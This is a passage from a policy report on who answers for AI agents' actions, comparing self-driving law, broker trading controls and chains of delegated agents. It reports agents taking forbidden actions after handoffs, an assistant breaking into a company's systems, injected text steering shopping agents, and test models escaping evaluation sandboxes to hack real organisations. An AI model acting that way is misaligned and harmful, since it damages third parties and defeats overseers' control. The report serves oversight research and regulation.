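The boundary between user and company responsibility is unclear, though. Interface's summary treats level 3 as the point where responsibility starts to shift, but a later passage groups levels 1 to 3 together as agents whose users are more clearly in charge. Interface also describes the British legislation as based on levels of autonomy. Under the 2024 Act, there are instead two yes-or-no questions: whether a feature passes the self-driving test, and whether it needs a user-in-charge. The man on the M40 gained his immunity when he switched the feature on.

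A gradual scale gives courts more flexibility after an accident, but a sharp line seems better for the user, who needs to know in advance whether she has to keep watching. A sharp line only works, though, if somebody has tested the agent beforehand, and Interface acknowledges that agents have no authorisation regime. Interface therefore leaves users with more responsibility for choosing an agent carefully. It also warns that if less control always meant less liability, people might carelessly use the most autonomous agents, expecting to be "off the hook". The British Act partly deals with this problem by keeping the user's duties on insurance, sobriety and the condition of the car.

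### Where an agent differs from a car

Driving is a difficult but bounded task. A car can steer, accelerate and brake, and traffic law specifies many of the ways it can go wrong. Interface asks whether anyone can define similar parameters for an agent, and leaves the question open. A tester might check a booking agent for wrong dates and duplicate payments but not think to check whether it would break into a cloud company's systems to find a card number.

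The driver is also in the car and has passed a driving test, whereas an agent's user may be asleep or in a meeting and has probably had no training. A provider can require the user to be present, as OpenAI did for some sensitive sites. She is then quite like a user-in-charge, or even an ordinary driver, but the agent saves her much less time.

An agent can sometimes stop more safely than a car can. An agent that hasn't yet paid for anything can stop without causing harm, while a car stationary on a motorway is still in danger. But once the agent has bought a non-refundable flight and the last affordable hotel room has gone, stopping leaves the woman with a flight and nowhere affordable to stay. An agent that stops halfway through reorganising a company's customer records may leave them worse than it found them. And if Alice's assistant had stopped after opening Z's systems to strangers, the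 files on them would still have been exposed.

There is also no evidence yet that the British scheme works for cars, because its main provisions are still not in force. Interface conceded the lack of evidence in 2025.

### Authorising one task at a time

One reply is that a regulator could authorise an agent for specific tasks rather than for general use. The British Act authorises a car feature by feature, for particular places and conditions, and requires that it be possible to tell which feature is on at any moment. A regulator could similarly authorise an agent to pay household bills of up to €200 each to listed payees, with automatic limits like those that brokers apply to their customers' orders. Another authorisation might cover rebooking cancelled trains. The company would answer for what the agent did within those tasks. For anything else, the user would be responsible, like an ordinary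 driver, and would have to approve each step.

This answers much of the objection about bounded tasks. It also helps with stopping, because the regulator could refuse to authorise a task that could not be stopped safely, or require the agent to reserve a room before it paid for the flight. The software itself would have to enforce the boundary. Section 48 suggests a fair rule, under which users would lose their protection if they disabled the limits but keep it if the agent crossed the boundary on its own.

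The approach is weaker when a task combines several features. To book a weekend away, an agent may need the woman's email, calendar and card as well as several websites, and features that each passed their tests could still cause a mistake when used together. Software updates are also difficult to handle. The Department for Transport has asked when a change to a car's software should require new authorisation, and an agent's provider may replace the underlying model several times a year. If every replacement required new tests, only large companies might be able to afford authorisation, but without any new tests the authorisation would soon be out of date.

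A regulator could start with payments, where the possible loss is easy to cap and the agent can usually wait. Legislators could also copy the British advertising rules without first building the rest of the scheme. According to Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026), from 7 January 2027 it will be an offence to market a vehicle as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" unless it has authorisation. A similar rule for agents would stop companies from selling a product as autonomous while requiring the customer, in their terms of service, to supervise it.

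## Brokers answerable for their customers' trading algorithms

American securities law has a longer record than the untested British rules on self-driving cars. Since July 2011, a broker that connects customers to a stock exchange has had to check their orders automatically before the exchange receives them. This applies even if a customer wrote the trading software and it sends orders faster than anyone can read them. The broker is a gatekeeper, meaning a firm that controls access to a market or service and has a legal duty to check what passes through. Amazon controls access to its shop but has no legal duty to check its customers' agents, so it isn't a gatekeeper in this sense.

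### Trading under a broker's name

Only registered brokers can be members of an American stock exchange, and everyone else has to trade through a broker. A broker sends its orders under an identifying code and is responsible for all trading under that code. By 2010 many brokers were letting hedge funds and other fast traders send orders under the brokers' codes. The customer's orders passed through the broker's systems under "direct market access" but went around them under "sponsored access". If nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange, traders called the access "naked".

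The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended naked access with Rule 15c3-5. The SEC (2010) cited an estimate that naked access made up 38 per cent of average daily trading in US shares. Some brokers relied on customers' assurances instead of running their own checks. Such a broker might not know what customers were trading in the broker's name, and could not stop them.

The SEC gave the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A broker could also lose money when a customer exceeded its limits. In 2009 the broker Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after a smaller broker that traded through it far exceeded its credit limits.

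### What the broker must check

The rule applies to every broker with direct access to an exchange or to an alternative trading system, a private venue that matches buyers and sellers. It covers orders from hedge funds and ordinary customers, as well as the broker's own trading.

| Requirement | What the broker must do | Can it give control to another broker? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit and capital limits | Reject orders that would exceed a limit set in advance for the customer or for the broker's own trading | No |
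| Erroneous orders | Reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates | No |
| Trading rules | Reject orders that break rules such as trading halts, or that the customer may not place | In some cases |
| Restricted access | Let only approved people and accounts use the trading systems | In some cases |
| Immediate reports | Make sure surveillance staff receive a report of each trade at once | In some cases |
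| Annual review | Test whether the controls work, and have the chief executive certify that they comply | No |

The controls must be "reasonably designed", so a broker doesn't break the rule just because one bad order gets through. A broker with only retail customers may choose different limits from one that serves high-speed traders.

The broker must keep all the controls under its "direct and exclusive control". The broker may buy the software from another company, or use an exchange's, but the supplier must be independent of the customer and only the broker may decide to change the limits. A customer can add tighter limits of its own, but the broker can't rely on them, because in the SEC's view the customer would then be "policing itself".

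The exception in the last column is narrow. Suppose a small broker deals with a company director, and a large broker sends the small broker's orders to the exchange. The small broker is more likely to know that the director may not trade her own company's shares this month. After a thorough review, the large broker can sign a written contract giving the small broker control of that check. The National Law Review reports that, according to SEC staff, the small broker must not be trading for its own account, since it would then be checking itself. The large broker must keep reviewing the small broker's work and remains responsible if the check fails. It can never hand over control of the financial limits or the checks for erroneous orders.

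### Forty orders in one second

Suppose a broker limits a customer's orders to the $25,000 in her account. Her agent misreads a news story and sends 40 orders of $1,000 in one second, each to buy shares in a different company. The broker's system lets the first 25 through because they total $25,000, and blocks the other 15, whether the customer wanted all 40 purchases or none. Nobody at the broker has to read the orders or understand the agent, and the customer doesn't have to be watching.

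The system counts orders sent, not trades completed, so it would block the twenty-sixth order even if only three of the first 25 had found a seller. The SEC allows a broker to discount open orders if a reasonable model predicts that many will never lead to trades. If the model predicted that half would lead to trades, the forty orders would count as $20,000 and the system would let them all through.

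A broker can also divide the limit among exchanges. If it allows $5,000 on each of five exchanges, the system would block the sixth $1,000 order to any one of them, even if the agent had sent nothing to the other four. If all forty orders had been identical, the check for duplicates might have stopped them much sooner.

The rule limits how much the agent can do before somebody notices, but it doesn't ensure that the first 25 purchases are sensible. The customer may now own $25,000 of shares she never wanted, and the rule doesn't require the broker to ask her about them. One commenter told the SEC that the rule was aimed at risks to the financial system, not protecting investors. The SEC replied that the two go together, which is true in a market crash but not when one customer's agent buys the wrong shares.

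The four questions still have clear answers. The broker sets a limit that neither the customer nor her agent can raise. The broker also gets immediate reports, can block further orders, and must answer to the regulator if its controls are poor. The customer decides what her agent should try to buy and usually bears the loss.

### The European rules

The EU's counterpart is Article 17(5) of MiFID II, a directive on financial markets that has applied since January 2018. It covers "direct electronic access", in which a client uses a firm's trading code to send orders straight to a trading venue. The firm may give this access only if it assesses whether the client is suitable, keeps the client within trading and credit limits, and monitors the client's trading for market abuse.

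The directive also requires the firm that provides access to have a written agreement with the client, under which the firm keeps its own responsibility under the directive. OpenAI's terms, by contrast, require the customer to supervise their agent.

Under the technical standards in a 2017 Commission regulation, only the firm providing access may set or change the limits on its clients' orders, much as in the American rule. It must reassess its clients' systems every year, concentrating on the riskiest. Firms that trade by algorithm must also have a "kill functionality" that immediately cancels all their unexecuted orders.

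However, the European rules on direct electronic access cover fewer customers. A client doesn't have such access if she can't choose the exact fraction of a second at which her order enters the market, which generally excludes people who trade through a broker's app. Connecting an agent to the app probably doesn't change this. Her broker still has other duties, but probably not those in Article 17(5).

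### Wedbush and its customers' orders

Wedbush, a Los Angeles broker, had about 50 customers with sponsored access, who together traded an average of 10 billion shares a month. Some customers were firms with hundreds or thousands of traders each. The SEC (2014) examined the period from July 2011, when the rule took effect, to at least January 2013.

About 80 per cent of these customers sent orders through platforms that Wedbush didn't own, where they could change the risk settings and switch off the ones meant to prevent illegal trades. Many of the platform providers had told Wedbush by email that it had exclusive control of the settings, but this was untrue. In November 2011 a senior vice president learned that a large customer had used a type of order that Wedbush had not authorised, for the second time that year.

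Wedbush also didn't know who most of the traders were. When it opened an account for a firm, it ran background checks on the firm's principals but not on its traders. One customer had thousands of "essentially anonymous" traders abroad, and exchanges repeatedly reported signs of market manipulation in its account. Late in 2011 three senior employees discussed the risk and decided to keep the customer but not to take on more like it. They ended the relationship in October 2012. At least two of the three received bonuses that depended partly on the division's profits, which depended largely on how much these customers traded.

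Wedbush admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay a $2.44 million penalty, according to the SEC (2014). Two of its officials agreed to pay more than $85,000 between them. If customers traded 10 billion shares a month for 18 months, the firm's penalty was about one dollar for every 74,000 shares.

A legal duty to check customers' orders therefore doesn't guarantee that a broker will check them, especially if the broker earns more when its customers trade more. But the rule made the case simple to decide. The SEC didn't have to choose between the trader, the trader's firm and the platform provider, because Wedbush was responsible for the controls. It also didn't have to show that a particular order had harmed anyone.

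### Knight Capital and its own algorithm

WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that the SEC's first case under the rule involved the broker's own algorithm. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital was handling 212 small orders from retail customers with routing software that still contained discontinued code. According to the SEC, the software sent millions of orders in 45 minutes, resulting in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades for each customer order.

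The SEC's order, as quoted by Courthouse News, put Knight's unwanted positions at about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. Knight lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). On average, it lost about $10 million for every minute the software ran. At that rate, it would have lost about $50 million while an employee spent five minutes understanding the problem and finding the right switch.

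Knight paid a $12 million penalty. The SEC criticised it for listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended without also asking how the routing software might malfunction. A control that compared the number of orders leaving the software with the 212 that had gone in could have stopped the malfunction within seconds. A company that tests whether its AI agent's approval button works likewise needs to ask what the agent could do without approval.

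Both failures happened after the rule took effect, though bad orders that brokers block seldom make the news. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body that supervises American brokers, still finds weaknesses in brokers' controls. Its *Market Access Rule* lists common ones, including limits that are unreasonable for the firm's business and reliance on other companies' tools that the broker doesn't understand. If the customer in the example had a $25 million limit, the broker would formally have a control, but it would never stop her agent.

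FINRA also distinguishes between hard blocks, which reject an order, and soft blocks, which hold it until an employee of the broker, rather than the customer, decides whether to release it. FINRA recommends that the employee record the reasons for releasing an order and that a supervisor review them.

### Robinhood lets in its customers' agents

In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents. It had about 27 million customers with money in their accounts, according to Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026). Customers can connect Claude, ChatGPT or another agent that supports the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI agents use outside services.

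Robinhood (2026) opens a separate account for the agent, which can trade only with the money the customer puts there. She gets a notification of every trade, can follow the agent's activity in the app, and can disconnect it with one tap. The separate account protects her money more than her privacy, because the agent can also read her other Robinhood accounts, including their numbers, balances and order histories, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*.

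At launch, agents were to show customers a preview of an order "when appropriate", but customers could tell their agents to trade without asking. By the end of October, Robinhood's product page listed approval of each trade as the default setting. Finder cites Robinhood's figures of about 200,000 agentic accounts and more than $1.6 billion in trades, or about $8,000 per account. Agents could at first trade only shares but can now also trade options and cryptocurrencies, with some restrictions.

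The separate account is probably the most useful of these protections, because it limits the customer's losses while she is asleep. Notifications are much weaker protection against a fast agent. If the agent makes 25 trades in a second, she gets 25 messages too late to prevent any of them.

Disconnecting the agent may not cancel orders it has already sent. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which the company wrote for employees testing its own agent before release, turning the agent off prevents new instructions but doesn't cancel or reverse an order that Robinhood has received. These are not the terms for the public, and many orders to buy shares go through too quickly to cancel anyway. But a customer with orders still waiting would be better off with a button that also cancelled them, as the European kill function does.

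### What "solely responsible" can settle

Robinhood told a financial news site that customers are "solely responsible for how the agents are built and any resulting actions", according to *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026). Robinhood also states in its disclosures that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. Customers must monitor their positions, although Robinhood warns in the same disclosures that AI-driven strategies may be hard to monitor or stop in real time.

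Terms like these can mostly settle who bears a trading loss. If the agent puts $5,000 into a share that then falls by half, the customer bears the $2,500 loss, as she would if she had chosen the share herself. Sophie Gerber, who runs a regulatory reporting company, told Adoni that such trades are very likely to be valid even under current terms. The customer would have a better case if she disconnected the agent and Robinhood kept accepting its orders, because the fault would be in Robinhood's system.

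The terms can't settle what a broker owes to its regulators. Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act or rules made under it. Under Rule 15c3-5, a broker remains responsible even for a control it has assigned to another registered broker by written contract, so a retail customer's click on "I agree" is unlikely to relieve it of responsibility. Regulators require brokers to supervise orders, even if Robinhood is right that it doesn't supervise the agents. FINRA told the SEC in 2010 that a broker must "control, monitor and supervise" all orders for which it is the broker of record.

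It is less clear which firm must run the checks under Rule 15c3-5, because the rule binds the broker with market access, not every broker in the chain. The Information reports that Robinhood earns money by sending customers' orders to trading firms and exchanges. If one of those trading firms sends an agent's order on to an exchange under its own identifying code, that firm must run the checks. The order would still be checked, but by a firm that the customer may never have heard of and that may not know an agent placed the order.

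Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, list other questions that Robinhood's terms leave open. An agent that chooses shares for someone might be giving investment advice, which the law regulates. It isn't clear whether the adviser would be the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it or the firm that licenses it to customers. Market manipulation law often depends on intent. "Spoofing", for example, means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone trades. If an agent discovers by itself that placing and cancelling orders moves prices, the customer and Robinhood might not have intended any manipulation.

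The lawyers overstate the effect of the statement that customers "assume all risk" when they read it as suggesting that the user is responsible even for the agent's criminal violations. A prosecutor would still have to prove every element of an offence against the user, including intent where the law requires it. Robinhood also still has its own duty to look for manipulation, whatever the user has agreed to.

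### What regulators thought of trading agents in 2026

FINRA's 2026 annual supervisory report treats AI agents as a new risk area, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. FINRA warns that an agent may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended or make decisions that are hard to follow. It recommends that brokers track what agents do, build in safeguards and work out where people need to oversee them. These are recommendations, so they don't establish how closely a broker must watch a customer's agent.

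The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators in the EU, issued a briefing in February on "AI-based algorithmic trading systems". Adoni considers this the clearest guidance in the EU so far, but still finds it unclear on agents. He says a trading system that counts as AI must comply with the AI Act. The lawyer Christiana Aristidou told him that the Act doesn't class algorithmic trading as high-risk. The Act's duties on human oversight therefore wouldn't apply, and oversight of a trading agent in the EU would depend mainly on financial law. Aristidou thinks the existing rules on algorithms could cover an agent that decides the price, quantity or timing of an order.

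In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, went furthest, calling it unrealistic to expect a person to review, approve or change each action at the speed of agentic trading. The Bank is instead considering kill switches and circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. The Knight Capital figures support Breeden's point about fast trading. Her point is weaker for customers whose agents rebalance their savings once a month, because they can easily spend two minutes approving the trades. Robinhood's default setting suits these customers if they leave it on.

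Breeden also warned that agents could all do the same thing at once. Suppose 100,000 customers use agents built on the same model, and each agent reacts to a headline by selling $1,000 of the same share. Together they would sell $100 million of it within seconds, though each order would be far below a $25,000 limit. This is plausible, since Adoni found that nine of ten major brokers and platforms that accept agents allow Claude. A broker that checks each customer separately would miss the combined sale, so a circuit breaker at the exchange would have to stop the fall in price.

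### What other industries could copy

The rule depends on three features of share trading, and few other things that agents do have all three. Brokers need a licence, so a regulator can find and punish them. Trading limits are easy to measure in dollars, shares or orders per second. Every order to an exchange must pass through a member of that exchange, whoever wrote the algorithm.

Payments come closest to the broker rule, because banks and card issuers need a licence and an agent that pays by card can't avoid the issuer. If the woman planning a weekend in Lisbon gave her agent a card with a €600 limit, the issuer could decline a payment of €601 even if she ran OpenClaw on her own laptop and had gone to bed. Robinhood already sells a virtual credit card for agents with a spending limit that the customer controls. To copy the broker rule, a legislator could also require issuers to set a maximum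 that the customer could lower but not raise. Neither limit would stop the agent from buying a ticket for the wrong weekend if the price was low enough.

Work email has a single point of entry, but the limits are harder to choose. The accountant's employer in Lyon could have capped an account at ten messages an hour. That would have slowed her agent's 60 reminders, but a wrong spreadsheet attached to the third message would still have gone out. The company could also limit how many customers an attachment can name, but a limit strict enough to stop every leak would also block a lot of ordinary work.

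No numerical limit in the rule would work for recruitment, because an agent could stay within any limit on rejections and still treat women unfairly.

The SEC estimated that 1,375 brokers would together spend about $114 million setting up their controls and $113 million a year after that, or roughly $83,000 and $82,000 each. It accepted that some smaller brokers might merge as a result. A similar expense could be trivial for OpenAI but too much for a five-person company selling a booking agent, so a legislator would do better to put the duty on card issuers, which already check payments for fraud.

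The broker model fits worst where an agent can do harm without passing through any regulated firm. Alice's assistant reached Z's servers over the open internet, where no broker checks the traffic. The provider of a hosted agent could check its own agent's traffic, but no one is in a position to do so for every self-hosted agent. The spending limit on Alice's card did not prevent the break-in, because the break-in required no payment.

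## Agents that call other companies' agents

A broker can block a customer's order because every order to an exchange has to pass through a broker. When agents from several companies pass a task along, no company is in that position.

Suppose a man in Brussels wants to fly to Athens and back in May, but may have to cancel because his mother is waiting for an operation date. He tells his personal agent to book a refundable fare for at most €400, then goes to bed. His agent passes the request to a travel agency's agent, which requests a seat from an airline's agent. The airline's agent calls a payment firm's agent to charge his card.

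### How a refundable ticket becomes a flexible one

The man's agent asks the travel agency for a "flexible" fare of "around €400". A hurried human assistant might reword the request in the same way. But some flexible fares let the passenger change the date but not get a refund, and the agency's agent finds one of these for €389. The airline's agent adds a cabin bag for €25, because most of the agency's customers take one, and the payment firm's agent charges €414. In the morning the man has a non-refundable ticket that is €14 over his limit.

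| Company | How its agent can lose a limit | What the company can see | When it can still cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of the man's agent | Rewords "at most" and "refundable" | His own words and the final confirmation | Until its agent agrees to the purchase |
| Travel agency | Searches for the wrong kind of fare, or adds a fee | The reworded request and the airline's offers | Until it orders the ticket |
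| Airline | Adds extras, or counts a voucher as a refund | The agency's order and the fare rules | At any time, if it is willing to return the money |
| Payment firm | Charges whatever the airline asks for | The amount and the card | Until it approves the payment |

The payment firm could have caught the extra €14 if it had known about the €400 limit, and a card with that limit would have blocked the payment without anyone having to step in. The firm couldn't have caught the wrong fare, because payments for refundable and non-refundable tickets look the same. The airline knows the fare rules but not what the man asked for. He is probably the first to notice either mistake, and by then he has to rely on the airline's goodwill, since EU consumer law gives no cooling-off period for plane tickets bought online.

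### Four companies with nothing to report

Suppose each company oversees its own agent conscientiously, and an employee at each one reviews this booking the next day. The agency's reviewer sees that the customer wanted something flexible for around €400 and got it for €389. The airline's reviewer sees a ticket and a bag sold at the published prices. The payment firm's reviewer sees a valid card and an amount that matches the airline's request. The reviewer at the company behind the man's agent has both his words and the confirmation, so she could find the mistake. But if her job is to look for misconduct, such as guessed passwords, she will see nothing wrong, because the agent was asked for a flight and bought one.

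Jenkins and colleagues note that a supervisor may see only the final output, even though the important event happened earlier in a task the agent had delegated, and that another company may hold the logs. An agent that coordinates other agents can be in the same position. In one version of *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), a test that uses a bank's cases, the coordinating agent receives only the other agents' written reports, and not what they saw or did.

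The trip may also involve more than four companies, and up to eight if all four agents run on other companies' models.

Jenkins and colleagues want researchers to develop a way to map such chains, recording what each company controls, what evidence it holds, and when the duty to monitor or intervene passes to the next company. For the trip, the agency might have to confirm the type of fare before ordering. EU law already has a simpler rule for some holidays. Under the Package Travel Directive, a company that sells a flight and a hotel together as a package is responsible for both, even when other companies provide them. The company does not have to monitor the agents that arrange the trip.

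### Article 25 and the companies behind a credit check

Article 25 of the AI Act covers chains of companies (European Commission, *Article 25*, version in force since 27 July 2026). Its main duties concern high-risk systems, so they don't apply to booking a flight. They would matter if the man asked to pay in instalments and the payment firm's agent first assessed his creditworthiness, which counts as a high-risk use from December 2027.

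The payment firm would be the provider if it had built the scoring system and used it under its own name. Under Article 25(1), another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market or in use. It also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies such a system, or if it gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk, as the Lyon accountant would have done if she had used her agent to rank job applicants.

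If the travel agency offers the instalments under its own brand, using the payment firm's scoring system, the agency becomes the provider. Unless a contract between the two companies allocates the duties differently, the agency must then make sure that people can oversee a system it may know very little about. The payment firm stops being the provider of that system but must cooperate. Under the Digital Omnibus, which made this duty more specific, the firm must, where relevant, supply adequate technical documentation, disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give the agency access for testing. A company that has clearly said its system must not be turned into a high-risk one doesn't have to help someone who does so.

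Calling another company's agent is not on the list, so the travel agency does not become the provider of the system that scores the man if its agent only forwards his request for credit.

Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk AI system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies an AI system, model, tool or service used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. If the payment firm's agent calls another company's agent to verify the man's income, the firm probably needs such an agreement with that company. Publishers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not, even if they release their models under the same kind of licence. Recital 89 encourages the exempt publishers to document their tools anyway.

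This works well for a supplier that the payment firm chose last year, but badly if the firm's agent picks one of twenty income-checking agents a second before using it, when nobody has time to sign an agreement. To comply, the firm would have to restrict its agent to suppliers it already has an agreement with, which would itself be a useful form of oversight. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report by a European think tank, also finds that real chains are often much more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act.

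Even if every agreement were in place, each company would have agreements only with the companies it deals with directly. The Act would still not make any of them responsible for checking that the man got the ticket he wanted.

### Whose data it is at each step

Data protection law divides responsibility for the trip differently. The travel agency, the airline and the payment firm each need the man's details for their own purposes, so each is probably a separate controller, as the accountant's employer was for its customers' details. As long as a company that hosts the agency's agent follows the agency's instructions, it is a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf. If it used the man's booking to train its own model, it would become a controller for that use. If the agency and the airline set up a shared booking system and decided together how it would use passengers' data,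 they would be joint controllers and would have to agree on who is responsible for what.

The GDPR's rule on handoffs would be useful elsewhere. A processor needs the controller's permission to bring in another processor. The first processor must pass on the same data protection duties by contract, and it remains fully liable to the controller if the second fails to perform them. If a similar rule protected the man's €400 limit, the agency would have to pass the limit on unchanged and would owe him €14 when the airline's agent ignored it.

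But the GDPR rule applies only between a controller and the firms working for it. When the agency sends the man's details to the airline, the airline becomes a separate controller, responsible for its own use of them, so no company is responsible for his data over the whole trip.

### What one agent passes to the next

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol, first released by Google, that lets agents from different companies find each other and exchange tasks. An agent publishes a "card" that describes it, and other agents send it messages and receive the results of its work. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, explain that a company can digitally sign its agent's card, but that A2A has no equivalent protection for the messages or results. The man's agent could therefore verify who published the travel agency's card, but the airline could not use A2A alone to verify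 that the man had said "flexible".

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), also from Google, adds mandates, which are signed digital records of what a person has approved, such as a particular ticket at a particular price, or the conditions for a purchase that the agent will make later. Altering a mandate after it is signed invalidates the signature. If the man had signed a mandate for one refundable return ticket at no more than €400, the payment firm could have compared the €414 charge with it. He would also have had good evidence in a dispute with the agency.

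A valid signature doesn't prove that the mandate contains what the person wanted. Chen and colleagues cite research in which text in product descriptions led agents to fill baskets with items their users had not intended to buy, and the resulting mandates were still valid. The man's agent could likewise write "flexible" into a mandate that he approves at midnight without reading it closely. The signature would then ensure that the wrong condition reached the payment firm unchanged.

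### Tying an agent's permission to a person

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general system. It would let a website or another agent check that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed the agent to do. The system extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards that people already use when they let a calendar app read their airline bookings or when they sign in to one website with an account from another.

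It uses three tokens, small digital files that a service can verify. An identity provider such as Google issues the first, which identifies the man. The second identifies his agent and can list its limitations. He signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and authorises the agent to act for him. It can specify what the agent may do, when the permission expires, and where a service can check whether he has withdrawn it.

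South and colleagues don't trust plain-language limits alone, so they suggest that a model translate an instruction such as "refundable fares only" into a rule that ordinary software can enforce, and that the user check the rule before it takes effect. They admit that the user may miss a mistake in the translation, and that people who receive too many approval requests stop reading them.

South and colleagues also propose that when an agent receives a task from another company's agent, it reply with its own precise interpretation of the limits, which the user or the first agent then approves. The travel agency's agent might have replied, "Total up to €420. Changes allowed, no refund." The man's agent could then have refused before anyone had paid. The agency would still have to keep to what it had confirmed, and they call the reliability of such third parties a critical point of failure.

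The tokens would also help in a legal dispute over apparent authority. An airline that had received a token limited to refundable fares could hardly argue that the agent appeared to have authority to buy a non-refundable fare.

Proof that the man authorised his agent does not show that anyone is watching it. OAuth was designed so that a service keeps its access when the user is offline, so the man's permission still works while he is asleep. The delegation token can include an address where services record what the agent does, but an overseer would still have to read that record in time to cancel the ticket.

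### Whether limits survive the handoffs

Three tests from 2026 measured how often agents lose limits. All three used agents within a single experimental system, so they don't show how often real companies' agents would lose them.

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 600 harmless office tasks in which the user had reserved some actions for herself. In one task, the agents had to check and prepare payments to suppliers but not make any until the user approved. There was no attacker, and the agents had the tools to take the forbidden actions. A single agent took a forbidden action in at most 1 per cent of tasks. When a supervising agent delegated the work, the rate rose to 2.7 per cent with one level of supervision and 19.8 per cent with three. The deeper hierarchies also had more agents and more handoffs, so depth may not be the only cause.

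Networks of equal agents with no overall supervisor took forbidden actions in less than 1 per cent of tasks, but they also finished fewer tasks, 86.1 per cent against 97.1. It's not obvious which result applies to the flight. None of the four companies can give the others orders, but the task passes down from one agent to the next as it would in a hierarchy. Putting a strong model in charge wasn't enough to prevent forbidden actions. A strong model that led weaker ones took them in 12.5 per cent of tasks, against 0.6 per cent for a team made up entirely of the strong model.

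*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how the wording of a requirement changes when one agent hands work to another. In its main example, one agent notices that a document needs a security review before anyone sends it outside the company. The handoff describes the missing approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent knows the approval is missing but does not treat that as a reason to stop, and asks to send the document.

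In one set of damaged handoffs, the receiving agent chose a forbidden action 85.2 per cent of the time. When the researchers restored the full description of the problem, the rate fell to zero. In a related comparison, stating explicitly that the agent had to stop reduced the rate from 81.2 per cent to zero, whereas stating only which condition was unmet reduced it to 73.4 per cent. An ordinary company would probably see fewer forbidden actions, because the researchers had instructed the receiving agents to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop them. Still, the difference suggests that "do not book unless the fare is refundable" is a much safer message to pass on than "the customer would like a refundable fare".

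Chen and colleagues tested a system in which one agent listed the user's requirements, ordinary software signed the list, and the software checked the final decision against it. With the main model, this reduced the share of attacked runs that ended in a violation from 69.4 to 9.0 per cent. When the attackers added one line before the agent made its list, violations rose from 14.6 to 37.5 per cent with that model and from 16.7 to 97.2 per cent with another. In all these cases, the list was already wrong when the software signed it. Stricter checks at that stage blocked all the attacks, but with the main model they also refused 45.8 per cent of harmless requests. The models were small and the tasks artificial, so larger models may do better.

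Handoffs that are fairly reliable individually may not be reliable enough over a whole chain. The €400 limit passes through three handoffs to reach the payment firm, and the refund condition passes through two to reach the airline. If each handoff independently preserved a limit 95 per cent of the time, both limits would arrive intact in 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, of bookings. At 99 per cent, at least one limit would still be lost or changed in about one booking in twenty.

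### Checking the ticket against the first request

It may be better not to depend on the handoffs. Xu and colleagues compared two defences. One checked every action against the user's original request, and the other passed a list of permissions down the chain that each agent could narrow but not widen. Checking against the original request reduced forbidden actions with every model setup they tried and lowered the share of finished tasks by 1.6 percentage points overall. Passing permissions down also blocked necessary work, lowering the share of finished tasks by up to 36.3 points.

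For the flight, this would mean sending the airline's final offer back to the man's agent before anyone pays. Software at the company that hosts his agent would check the offer against a rule he has confirmed, which requires a refundable fare and a total of at most €400. He would not have to trust the agency or the airline to preserve his wording. If he ran his own agent on a laptop, the check would have to run there too.

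This also solves a problem with passing the limits on. An airline that learns a customer will pay up to €400 has a reason to offer him a ticket for €399. The airline needs to know that he wants a refundable fare, but not his maximum price. A mandate that discloses both to everyone in the chain would protect him from overspending by €14, but might cost him more than that in lost discounts.

The provider of the man's agent would then oversee the result, but not the chain of agents that produced it. It would catch the wrong ticket, but it wouldn't notice if the agency's agent had sent his passport details to six other companies while looking for a seat.

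### Irregular's tests of other companies' models

In 2026, four AI companies learned how easily two firms can each rely on the other. Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv, tests AI models for their developers, including how well the models can break into computer systems. During its tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered the systems of real organisations. The tests should have taken place in closed simulations with fictional targets, but the models had internet access.

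The developers supplied the models, and Irregular supplied the environment meant to contain them. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was untrue "due to a misunderstanding between our evaluation partner and us", according to Anthropic's statement in Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were also running without their usual cyber safeguards because the purpose was to measure what they could do. Containment therefore depended mainly on the environment, and the two firms had different ideas of how closed it was.

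Anthropic found its three incidents by searching the records of 141,006 test runs for cases like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. It had access to the evidence all along, but nobody recognised the problem while the tests were running. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July, and OpenAI disclosed one of its own on 4 August.

Meta followed a day later, when its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". He said that Meta had learned of the breach from Irregular and would publish a full account once it had the facts (statement quoted in Hamit (2026), *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). He explained how the model had reached the internet, but not who should have been watching it.

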